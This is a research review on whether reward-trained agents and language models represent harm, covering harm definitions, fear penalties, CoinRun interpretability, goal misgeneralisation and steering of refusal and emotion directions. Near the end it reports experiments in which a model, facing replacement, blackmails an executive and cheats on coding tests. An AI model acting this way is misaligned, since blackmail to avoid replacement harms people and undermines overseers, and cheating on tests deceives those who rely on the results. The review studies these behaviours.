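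Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, proposed a rival definition that uses a default level of utility instead of a default action. As Richens and colleagues restate it, an action harms someone if it causes her to end up below that level when another available action could have led to a better outcome. Under this definition, treatment 1 harms any patient who dies but would have survived treatment 2. Richens and colleagues object that harm in medicine is normally measured against giving no treatment, though they accept the stricter comparison with the other treatment when a doctor can tell in advance which one a patient needs.

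Beckers and colleagues also object that an action can be one of the causes of a bad outcome without being harmful. In their example, an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sniper would have shot him. As they read it, the rival definition counts the officer's decision as harmful because it allows us to imagine a rescue in which the other sniper holds fire. They say their own definition handles the examples in the philosophical literature.

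The counterfactual definition has trouble with similar cases. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients in 100, but the definition counts only 10 of them as harmed, because the disease would have killed the others. Many people would say that the drug harmed all 20. Richens and colleagues have a variant that leaves out selected consequences of an action. If Alice robs Bob moments before Eve would have, the variant leaves out the fact that Alice's theft prevented Eve's, so it counts Alice as having harmed Bob. But someone has to decide which consequences to leave out, and a machine that calculated harm by any of these definitions would have to get those judgments from its designer or learn them from people.

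### Whether aversion to harm is consistent

More recent critics have argued that minimising counterfactual harm can lead to irrational choices. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three hypothetical ways to manage latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill:

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
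| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 are cured with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop a less resistant form, 1/6 are cured without side effects |

The outcomes are ranked from worst to best as death, extensive resistance, lesser resistance, latent infection, cure with side effects, and cure without side effects. Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm. The same is true of weak antibiotics compared with strong ones. But at least two-thirds of patients are worse off with weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A doctor who switched from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones, would end up with a more harmful option than the one she started with.

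This measure counts how many patients are worse off but not how much worse off they are. The formula for treatments 1 and 2 includes the amount. If the default also stays fixed, each action has a single harm-adjusted score, so ranking actions by score cannot produce a cycle. Cycles can occur again if the default changes with every comparison.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare only average utilities, which would make treatments 1 and 2 equally good. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) also defends comparisons without counterfactuals. It argues that they can detect the harmful treatment in an example that two defenders of counterfactuals used, provided both approaches use the same information.

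Another objection, by Gelman and Mikhaeil, involves Russian roulette. One gun kills with probability 1/6 and another with probability 1/7. They consider a rule that gives 1 point for surviving the 1/6 gun when the 1/7 gun would have killed you, and half a point for surviving the 1/7 gun when the 1/6 gun would have killed you. If the two results are independent, the expected score is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 for the 1/6 gun and half of 6/7 × 1/6, or 3/42, for the 1/7 gun, so the more dangerous gun ranks higher under this rule.

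Koch and colleagues reply that the mistake is applying those weights to roulette. They use the same numbers for a judge who can release a defendant or impose bail. Bail would prevent a new arrest for about 14% of defendants but cause one for about 12%. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the defendants whom the court made worse off. Koch and colleagues prove that such preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms if they are defined over everything that could have happened, not only over what did happen. This answers the charge of inconsistency but does not show that the preferences are good.

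### Putting harm into a reward

A designer with a causal model can include harm in the reward. Richens and colleagues modify the usual equation for learning values by subtracting λ times the harm at each step from that step's reward. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the harm rate at each step as the share of people in a given situation who would do worse under one action than under another.

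The program being trained might still receive only a number, as the kitchen program did. A better objective can change which actions get the most reward without giving the program a representation of whoever was hurt.

Theorem 4 concerns which actions maximise an objective, and it places no limit on what a trained system can represent. A hospital program rewarded for every recovery, for example, may learn to recognise an allergy because this helps it predict who will die. It could then represent that treatment 2 would kill a patient who would have recovered without it, even though its reward does not distinguish that death from any other.

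### What a capable agent must have learned

A later theorem supports the idea that agents learn more than their rewards contain. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. This model gives the probability that any given action in one situation will lead to another.

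The proof shows how to extract this model from the agent's choices. For example, suppose that sliding a pan past the hotplate sometimes knocks it to the floor, and that the agent can always pick it up again. An experimenter has the agent slide the pan 100 times and commit, with its first action, to a goal of either at most 20 falls or more than 20. A competent agent will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve, which reveals whether falls are rare or common. The experimenter can estimate the probability of a fall by changing the number 20 and noting where the agent switches goals.

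If the true probability is p, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the greatest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle, and δ (delta) is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. An agent that always does as well as possible on goals of up to 101 subgoals must have learned a probability of 0.2 to within about 0.06. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 situations and five actions. This version recovered fairly accurate models even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

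The theorem assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other, so it doesn't cover death or permanent injury. For an accident with a probability of 0.001, the same formula allows an error of about 0.0045, so a very capable agent might treat the accident as impossible. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that have learned to pursue just one goal, and an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes act at random and to environments they can only partly observe, but it still assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other.

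Richens and colleagues also say that their theorem proves only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent plans with one, and that they make no deeper claims about what the agent knows. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) addresses harm more directly, using an AI system's behaviour to estimate what the system believes about the harm its decisions cause. Its definition of harm is again counterfactual and requires a measure of how well off people are.

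Such a model may still lack the information needed to recognise harm. If an agent sees only that a patient is ill and later whether she has recovered, a perfect model gives a 0.8 probability of recovery for both treatments and contains no information about which deaths treatment 2 caused. If the agent can also observe who is robust, resistant or allergic, the same kind of model predicts what each treatment would do to each patient. Those predictions are enough to work out the harm, even if the designer rewarded only recoveries.

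## Experiments on game-playing and control agents trained with reward

In principle, a hospital program rewarded only for recoveries could learn which patients a treatment would kill. Experiments are needed to show whether real programs learn facts about hazards that their rewards leave out. Most of these experiments use video games and simulated robots, where an agent, the program that chooses the actions, can die thousands of times without damaging anything. "Death" here usually means only that the episode ends.

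### Agents that forget what killed them

The kitchen program stores its value for the hotplate as a separate number, so learning about something else doesn't change it. A deep Q-network, or DQN, computes all its values with a single neural network, so an adjustment for one situation can change the values of others. A DQN usually trains on a store of recent experiences. Once the agent has learned to avoid a disaster, it has no new experiences of it, and the old ones eventually drop out of the store. Training then no longer keeps the disaster's value low, so the agent can gradually return to the behavior that led to it.

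*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first version 2016) shows that a bigger penalty does not solve this problem, because the agent loses the penalty when the experience leaves its store. Keeping every experience only slows the forgetting. If 100 of an agent's first 10,000 steps were disasters, they make up 1% of its training material. After 10 million steps with no further disasters, they make up 0.001%.

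The researchers designed a simple game in which a player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn, the player moves about 0.01 left or right and receives a reward equal to its position. If it goes past 1, it falls off, so it should climb until it is near the edge and then step back. A DQN soon learned to avoid falling, but with more training it began to move right from every position, even at the edge. In Cart-Pole, where the agent must balance a pole on a moving cart, a DQN kept failing at a constant rate.

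Lipton and colleagues' remedy, called intrinsic fear, adds a second neural network with its own record of disasters:

1. The agent plays and stores its experiences as usual.
2. After a disaster, the program copies the last few states before it into a "danger" store and the earlier states of that episode into a "safe" store. The number of states that count as dangerous is the fear radius.
3. The second network, the fear model, trains on equal numbers of states from the two stores. It learns to output F, the probability that a state will lead to disaster within the fear radius.
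4. The DQN's training rule subtracts a multiple of F from the value it aims for:

target = reward + best value in the next state − λF

Here λ is the fear factor, which rises gradually from 0 to its full value during training. Disasters are rare enough that the danger store can keep them all, so the fear model keeps training on them throughout.

In the hill game, λ was 40 and the fear radius was 5. Suppose F near the edge is 0.9 after a step to the right and 0.2 after a step to the left. The rule subtracts 36 from the target for stepping right and 8 from the one for stepping left. The extra height from going right is worth only 0.02, so the agent learns to step left.

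All the agents with a fear model stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, some fear models with a fear radius of 5 gave a warning only in the last five moves, when it was too late to keep the pole from falling, so the researchers increased the radius to 20. They also tried training the DQN more often on its past disasters, without a fear model, but this did not help.

The results were mixed on three Atari games, where the researchers counted each lost life as a disaster. In Asteroids, the agent with a fear model scored higher and died less often than the ordinary DQN. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the agent with a fear model learned to score, while the DQN never did. In Seaquest, it scored higher but died about as often as the DQN. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have found a strategy that traded lives for points. As in the kitchen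 example, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty.

They also prove a limit on how much reward an agent can lose through this kind of caution. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the fear model is perfect, and the best ordinary policy spends at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of its time in danger. The fear penalty would then lower that policy's score by at most λε per step. The best policy under the penalty must score at least as well after the penalty is subtracted, so it also gives up at most λε of reward per step. With the Atari setting of λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, it loses at most 0.005 per step. With λ = 40 and the same ε, the limit is 0.4, a large share of the maximum reward of 1.

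The fear model comes closer to representing danger than the kitchen program's Q does. If it predicts a disaster where none is near, it is wrong regardless of the agent's reward. But a programmer had to specify which states were disasters, and F does not distinguish between them. In Cart-Pole, the pole can fall left or right and the cart can run off either end of the track, and F gives a single probability that any of the four will happen. The agent also uses F only during training. It chooses actions using values that already combine fear and reward. The name "intrinsic fear" describes this penalty and is not evidence that the agent feels anything.

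A later design does use its estimate of danger to choose actions. Moazami and Doerschuk (2020), in *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that has no model of reward. One network predicts the state that would follow each possible action, and another estimates how dangerous that state would be. The agent takes the action with the least predicted danger. To train the danger estimate, the program works backwards from each failure. With a discount of 0.9, the final state has a danger of 1, the one before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81.

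This agent learned Cart-Pole in fewer steps than several standard methods. But Cart-Pole gives a point for every step the pole stays up, so surviving longer always means scoring higher. The game therefore cannot show whether the agent would keep track of danger if surviving did not raise its score.

### Learning to avoid death from staged examples

These agents have to fail before they can learn what to avoid, which would be unacceptable for an expensive robot or a car. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to teach an agent about a fatal area from a few examples. Their agent moves through a simulated street scene and receives a reward only for reaching a goal. Entering the fatal area ends the episode without any penalty, so an ordinary agent gets no direct signal that entering was a mistake.

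The researchers staged 38 short sequences in which the agent approached the fatal area and 38 in which it moved elsewhere. A network with a memory learned to tell the two kinds apart. During the agent's own training, this network compared the agent's last three views with the remembered sequences. If their resemblance to an approach to the fatal area passed a threshold, the agent received a penalty. For comparison, another agent had a memory of single images instead of sequences.

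| Agent | Average steps survived, out of 150 | Average reward from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No memory of danger | 115 | 0 |
| Single images | 61 | 0.000 |
| Sequences, low threshold | 129 | 0.001 |
| Sequences, middle threshold | 135 | 0.000 |
| Sequences, high threshold | 108 | 0.001 |

With the middle threshold, the agent survived about 18% longer than the agent with no memory. With single images, it died much sooner. The penalty from its memory was meant to warn it about death, but the memory produced a small penalty at every step, so the agent could reduce its total penalty by dying and ending the episode.

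The rewards do not support Sanchez and colleagues' claim that their agent can solve this kind of task. The agents almost never reached the goal, whereas an earlier method that started from a known good policy averaged 0.769. An agent that stood still would have survived all 150 steps. The experiment shows that a few staged examples can make an agent more cautious, but not that the agent can recognise a danger and work around it.

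The paper also compares the low threshold to an anxiety disorder, in which people treat too many things as threats. The comparison is only about the range of things the agent avoids, not whether it is anxious.

### Keeping a cost separate from the reward

In all these designs except Moazami and Doerschuk's, danger becomes a deduction from reward. Many engineers still build agents this way. In *Real-Time Motion Planning with Dynamic Hazards* (2026), an agent has to steer around moving hazards. It receives 25 for reaching its goal and loses 2 for hitting a hazard or leaving the permitted area. Either event ends the episode, so the agent also loses its chance of the 25. The agent's pictures show the hazards and the boundary in different colours, but the reward is the same for hitting a hazard as for crossing the boundary.

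Constrained reinforcement learning gives the agent two numbers instead, a reward and a cost. The designer sets a limit on the cost, and training looks for the policy with the most reward among those that stay within the limit. Suppose a robot has two routes:

| Route | Reward | Steps in a hazard zone |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 20 |
| Long | 60 | 2 |

With a penalty of 1 per hazardous step, the short route scores 80 and the long one 58, so the robot takes the short route. With a penalty of 3, the short route scores 40 and the long one 54, so the robot takes the long route. But if the reward for the short route later doubles to 200, its score rises to 140 and the robot goes back to it. A limit of five hazardous steps rules out the short route regardless of its reward. In practice, a common training method still subtracts a penalty for hazardous steps from the reward, but raises the penalty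 whenever the agent exceeds the limit.

Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks from OpenAI, reports cost separately in this way. Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, used a version of it in which every step inside a hazard zone has a cost of 1. They first trained one network to reach a goal with no hazards around. They then froze that network, added hazards, and trained an "instinct" network to override it. The instinct network sees the situation and the action that the first network proposes, and outputs an action of its own and a number m between 0 and 1. The agent then performs the mixture

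final action = m × proposed action + (1 − m) × instinct action

When m is 1, the proposed action goes ahead unchanged, and when m is 0, the instinct network fully determines the action. The researchers then combined the trained instinct network with an untrained network that had to learn a different task. This agent entered hazard zones much less often during training than an ordinary agent and performed about as well on the task.

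The signal that trained the instinct network is a strange stand-in for harm. The reward for each step was

(1 − 100h) × m × progress × 15

where h is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere, and progress is how much closer the agent has come to its goal. If m is 1 and the agent moves 0.01 closer, it receives 0.15 on safe ground and −14.85 in a hazard. But if it moves 0.01 *away* from its goal while in a hazard, two negative numbers multiply and the formula gives +14.85. The hazard is the same in both cases. The formula may still work well enough in training, since it discourages the agent from crossing a hazard to reach its goal, but its sign does not track whether the agent is in a hazard.

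Other designs estimate danger outside the agent. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a "shield" that calculates the risk of each action and blocks those above a threshold the user sets. If every action is too risky, the shield allows only the safest. The agent and shield together can avoid a hazard even if the agent has learned nothing about it. Anyone asking whether a system represents danger therefore has to specify which part they mean.

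In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent has one network that learns to predict which places in a maze are hazardous and another that learns to predict what will happen next. The first network identified 20–30% of the hazardous states after an initial 30,000 steps and became reliable after about 500,000.

Separating cost from reward lets a designer treat harm differently from other losses, but the agent still has to learn from somewhere else that the cost stands for harm. The separation does solve one problem with the kitchen program's Q, because a large reward no longer hides the hazard. A network that predicts the cost also represents something distinct from reward, since it can be right about the cost and wrong about the reward. But it represents only that something will add to the cost. Like Q, its prediction could stay correct after the hotplate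 had permanently cooled. A designer could also use the same method to limit a robot's electricity use or noise.

### What people bring to a new game

People rarely start a game with so little information. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people rely on what they already know in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a game with ladders, spikes, a hostile pink creature, a key and a door. The player has to fetch the key and reach the door, and touching the creature or landing on the spikes sends the player back to the start. They told players how to move but didn't explain the goal or the hazards.

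They then redrew the game in several ways without changing how it worked. A different group of 120 people played each version. The last column shows the average number of deaths divided by the average time.

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Deaths per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 2.6 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 2.2 |
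| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 2.6 |
| All visual knowledge of objects removed | 20 | 40 | 2.0 |

People who could see spikes and an angry creature died less than a third as often before finishing as people who saw plain blocks. They had never seen these particular spikes before, so they must have already known something about what spikes do. Misleading pictures slowed people down even more than plain blocks did, which suggests that players acted on what the objects appeared to be.

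The deaths are weaker evidence about hazards than they first appear, because the redrawn versions also disguised the key, the door and the ladders. People therefore spent longer wandering and had more chances to die. Deaths per minute rose by less than half when plain blocks replaced the pictures. A version that disguised only the spikes and the creature would better measure what people know about danger.

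The full game was too hard for the reinforcement learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues tested one on a smaller game. This agent received an extra reward for finding situations it could not predict, because agents without this reward came nowhere near finishing even after 10 million steps. In an early comparison, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the agent needed about 4 million with either. Hiding what the objects were, where they were, or what could be climbed did not significantly affect the agent's performance. It slowed down only when things that worked alike were given different appearances, which nearly doubled the number of steps. The researchers attribute this to the design of its network, which processes similar patterns in similar ways.

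At first, a spike was just another pattern of pixels to this agent, partly because the experiment compared adults with a network that had no prior experience. People also have to learn about hazards, and Dubey and colleagues cite evidence that infants can't distinguish a step they can walk down from a cliff until about 18 months. The comparison shows how little a new agent knows about danger, but not what an agent can know after training on many games or on human experience.

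### Inside an agent that plays CoinRun

Researchers have looked closely for knowledge of hazards inside networks trained to play CoinRun, a game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts on the left of each level and has to reach a coin on the right. Touching a hazard, such as a buzzsaw or an enemy, kills it at once. The coin is the only source of reward, so death carries no penalty, and hazards lower the score only by stopping the character from collecting the coin.

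In 2020 Jacob Hilton and colleagues examined an agent that trained on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps and failed about one level in 200. Its network takes one small image at a time as input and has no memory. It outputs the probabilities of its next actions and a value, which here is roughly an estimate of its chance of getting the coin.

The researchers used attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network's internal activity raises or lowers its output. They grouped the activity in one middle layer into a few features, some of which responded to coins, some to buzzsaws and some to enemies moving in a particular direction. Coins tended to raise the network's value estimate, while buzzsaws and enemies tended to lower it, so the network had learned to detect hazards that were not part of its reward.

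The network could also misidentify buzzsaws. At one point the value dropped from 94% to 85% for a single step, mostly because the character, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw feature. The picture also contained a real buzzsaw, but it was not the main cause of the drop. Misclassifying the character as a buzzsaw looks like the kind of error that indicates a representation.

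To check that the features mattered, the researchers edited the network by hand to make it blind to one type of hazard at a time. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed it:

| Version | Killed by a buzzsaw | Killed by an enemy moving left | Killed by an enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
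| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit made the agent about 34 times as likely to die on a buzzsaw and no more likely to die on an enemy. This is strong evidence that the feature helps the agent avoid buzzsaws in particular. But the edit produced only about 39% of the increase that making buzzsaws invisible did, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

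Training on varied levels seems to have been important. Hilton's team trained further agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged what share of each agent's features they could interpret. The average was about 20% with 100 levels and 84% with 100,000. The agents trained on 100 levels finished about 63% of new levels, compared with 99% for those trained on 100,000. One agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level took, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. The difference in interpretability is large, though the judgments were subjective and the researchers sometimes had clues about which agent they were judging.

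These results support the idea that a reward-trained network can represent hazards as well as a score, but they do not show that it represents hazards as harmful. In CoinRun, a buzzsaw only ends the level, so "this would injure the character" and "this would prevent me from reaching the coin" are correct in exactly the same situations. The agent had no reason to learn the difference and no evidence to learn it from.

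### When the agent has learned something else

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained CoinRun agents with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they usually ran past the coin to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation: an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. They found that the agent published by Hilton and colleagues also ignored the moved coin, which makes its coin feature harder to interpret than it first seemed.

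The reward was correct in every training level, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, which is the problem of several contents fitting one history. In another experiment, reported in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, mostly by bumping into it. Even this small difference might be due to the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

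Langosco and colleagues also compared the agent's actions with its value estimates. Across 950 images from different stages of a level, the estimates were much higher near the end, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. They then let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. Its value estimates were highest just before the wall, so an agent acting on them would have stopped there, but it kept going right in all 114 trials. Neither its value estimates nor its actions tracked the coin. An agent's value estimates therefore don't reliably show what drives its behaviour, and they can't be reliably inferred from that behaviour.

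Placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere. These results also suggest that the buzzsaw feature may be more robust than the coin feature because buzzsaws appeared in many places during the original training, while the coin was always at the end.

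An agent could learn to recognise a hazard by the wrong feature, just as it can with a goal. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. Similarly, an agent that learned to avoid glowing orange hotplates might touch a black one that was just as hot.

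### The Minecraft agent and the villager

In an agent called VPT, the mistake led to an attack on a game character. VPT plays Minecraft, in which players gather materials and make tools. It first learned to imitate people from 70,000 hours of video, then trained by reinforcement for more than 230,000 hours of game time to make a diamond pickaxe. It normally begins by finding a tree and hitting the trunk until it yields wood.

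In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves. In about 30% of episodes, VPT punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches. The researchers think it mistook the villager for a tree trunk. They had to arrange the scene carefully, using invisible blocks to keep the villager still. When villagers were free to move, VPT sometimes attacked them but stopped after they ran away.

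If the researchers are right, VPT misidentified the villager, so its behaviour is weak evidence about whether it represents harm. Similarly, a person who drives over a pile of leaves without knowing there is a hedgehog inside may still know that cars kill hedgehogs. To test whether VPT distinguishes harming a villager from chopping wood, an experimenter would have to use a villager that VPT recognises as a villager and make attacking it useful.

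Jucys and colleagues also tried letting VPT attack only when it gave attacking a probability of at least 99%. It stopped hitting the villager but later got stuck while trying to dig and could not finish its task. The rule made the agent more cautious about everything but gave it no information about who could get hurt. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only one trained agent and that another training run might have produced different mistakes.

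### How these agents do on the five tests

Several systems have a state distinct from both avoidance and value, but mostly because engineers built one in. Lipton and colleagues' fear model and the learned cost model are separate networks with separate training signals. The CoinRun result is more interesting because nobody designed the buzzsaw feature. The feature is distinct from the avoidance response, since it was briefly active at the crouching character without changing what the agent did. It is also distinct from value, since it covers only one of the things that affect value. The stricter check, in which a reward outweighs the risk, is not possible in CoinRun because death ends the level and no reward can follow.

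The CoinRun agent distinguishes between kinds of hazard, such as buzzsaws and enemies, and this affects how it moves. The game offers no way to test whether it can distinguish between kinds of harm, because buzzsaws and enemies kill the character in the same way. A fairer test of specificity would use a game in which, for example, fire and poison call for different remedies.

There is little evidence on revision. Once training has stopped, the CoinRun agent cannot revise anything, because its network stays the same and it sees only the current picture. If the buzzsaws were switched off but looked the same, it would keep dodging them. Moazami and Doerschuk's agent is a better candidate because it predicts the result of each action, so correcting those predictions could change its choices at once. Their experiments measured how quickly it learned to balance a pole, which does not test this.

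The contrast between people and agents is clearest in transfer. Dubey and colleagues' human players avoided spikes they had never touched, while their agent had to learn about every object from scratch. Grbic and Risi's instinct network still helped the agent avoid hazards in new tasks, but the hazard zones were of the same kind and the agent had a dedicated sensor for them. Sanchez and colleagues' agent learned from staged examples, but these involved the same fatal area it later had to avoid. No agent in these experiments recognised an unfamiliar kind of hazard by what the hazard could do.

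None of the agents passes the test of representing who is harmed. In most of the games, only the character the agent controls can die, and its death affects the score only by ending the game. The Minecraft villager is a separate victim, but VPT's reinforcement training rewarded progress towards a pickaxe, and the experiment did not measure whether the agent represented the villager as worse off. VPT had at least learned from videos of human players, who usually know what a villager is, whereas a network trained only on CoinRun's pixels and rewards has no comparable source of information about who can be hurt.

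## Experiments on language models trained with reward

Unlike a network trained only on CoinRun, language models encounter burns, hospitals and warning labels in text before they receive any reward. In the first stage of training, pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. It will predict the rest of "She leaned on the hotplate and" better if it has learned that hot metal burns skin. In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant, partly by rewarding some answers more than others.

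Language models learn from text before they are trained with reward, which makes results harder to interpret. A finished model may represent harm because of the text it learned from, and reward may only have changed how it uses that representation. Researchers can separate the two influences by comparing a model before and after post-training, or by giving the same reward in different circumstances.

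### Judging harm and saying no

Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests. A model could learn this with an internal state that means only "say no", much as the robot arm could learn to pull back from a hotplate without representing burns. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a representation of harm separate from refusal in three small open models, two Llama models and one Qwen model.

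Each layer of a language model holds a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word it processes. Researchers search these lists for a direction, which is a pattern in the numbers that varies with one concept. One method is to average the lists for each of two kinds of text and subtract one average from the other. If harmful requests averaged (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2), the harmfulness direction would be (4, 0), though real lists contain thousands of numbers. An experimenter can then steer the model by adding the direction to its numbers to strengthen the concept, or subtracting it to weaken the concept.

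Zhao and colleagues compared the activity at two points: the end of the user's request, and the end of the standard formatting that follows it, just before the reply begins. Models refuse most harmful requests, so harmfulness and refusal normally go together. The informative cases were the mistakes, in which a model had answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. For each of these, the researchers calculated

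score = similarity to refused harmful requests − similarity to answered harmless requests

A request with a similarity of 0.7 to the harmful group and 0.4 to the harmless group would score +0.3, which puts it nearer the harmful group. At the end of the request, harmful requests were on average nearer the harmful group even when the model answered them, and harmless requests were nearer the harmless group even when the model refused them. Some of the harmful requests that the models answered still scored as harmless. At the end of the formatting, the average score instead matched whether the model refused.

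The researchers then calculated a harmfulness direction from the first point and a refusal direction from the second. In one of the Llama models, the two had a similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means identical. Steering with either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so the researchers could not tell from refusals alone whether the directions represented different things.

To find out, Zhao and colleagues added a question after the request, asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, a model that judges the request harmful and a model that merely says no will now give opposite answers:

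| Steering on a harmless request | Usual answer to whether it could cause harm |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Stronger harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Stronger refusal direction | No |

Strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgment of the request, while strengthening the refusal direction left the answer at "No". Weakening the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly" for harmless requests, as expected if that direction mainly controls whether the model gives a negative answer. These models therefore resemble S.M. in one respect, since a judgment about harm can be separated from the response that usually goes with it.

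The harmfulness direction also varied with the kind of risk, whereas the refusal directions for different risks were more alike. This is weak evidence that the model represents specific kinds of harm. Requests about fraud and poison use different words, so their average activations would differ even if the model did not represent the difference between losing money and being physically injured.

A second difficulty is that developers train models to refuse all of the kinds of harmful requests used, so the direction might represent "people disapprove of this" rather than "this could hurt someone". Many of the harmless requests that the models wrongly refused contained alarming words but still scored as harmless, which is evidence that the direction doesn't only respond to such words. To distinguish harm from disapproval, though, an experimenter would need to test a danger that breaks no rule,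 such as a person taking too many painkillers by mistake.

### A fear direction and a dose of painkiller

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting with 171 emotion words such as "calm", "afraid" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 stories in total. The researchers averaged the model's activity over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed patterns that were also prominent in unemotional text, which left one direction in the model's activity for each emotion.

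The researchers tested the directions on messages in which a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, changing only the number of milligrams. They measured how active each direction was just before the model's reply. According to a summary for general readers, Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the "afraid" direction became steadily more active as the dose rose towards life-threatening amounts, and the "calm" direction became less active.

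In another version, the user reports feeling great and asks for help getting more. The researchers compared a dose of 1,000 mg with one of 8,000 mg, which is about twice the usual daily limit for an adult. Activity in the early layers, which mostly reflect individual words, showed no clear pattern, but in the later layers the "terrified" direction was much more active for the higher dose. The user had described no injury and expressed no fear, so the model must have combined the number with what it had learned about the drug.

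This comes closer to representing danger than anything the game-playing agents did, because the activity rises in response to a possible injury to someone else before any harm has occurred. The direction represents the concept of fear rather than danger, but its activity is unlikely to rise with the dose unless another part of the network distinguishes safe amounts from unsafe ones. Remembered phrases might explain part of the effect, because medical texts mention particular doses alongside overdoses, but they explain a steady rise across many doses less well.

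### Effects on preferences and conduct

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the emotion directions affected what the model did, since a direction can carry information that the model never uses. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, putting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

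Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to score high, and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low. Steering with "blissful" while the model processed an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity evenly matched with another would win about 77% of the time after gaining 212 points and about 15% after losing 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering with a direction closely matched its original correlation with preference.

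Steering also changed how often the model misbehaved. In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Steering it slightly toward "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering it slightly toward "calm" reduced it to 0%. In another test, the model had to write code that could not pass its tests without cheating. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the researchers raised the "desperate" signal from well below its normal level to well above it. In some of these cases, the model's written reasoning still seemed composed.

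Strengthening either the "happy" or the "sad" direction reduced blackmail. The two should have had opposite effects if the directions only recorded how good or bad a situation was, so they carry more information than that. Weakening "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model then expressed fewer reservations about what it was doing. However, desperation and nervousness are reactions to trouble and don't describe what the trouble is. A more direct test for danger would be to strengthen "afraid" after a user reports a safe dose and check whether the model starts to warn about an overdose.

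### Where the directions come from

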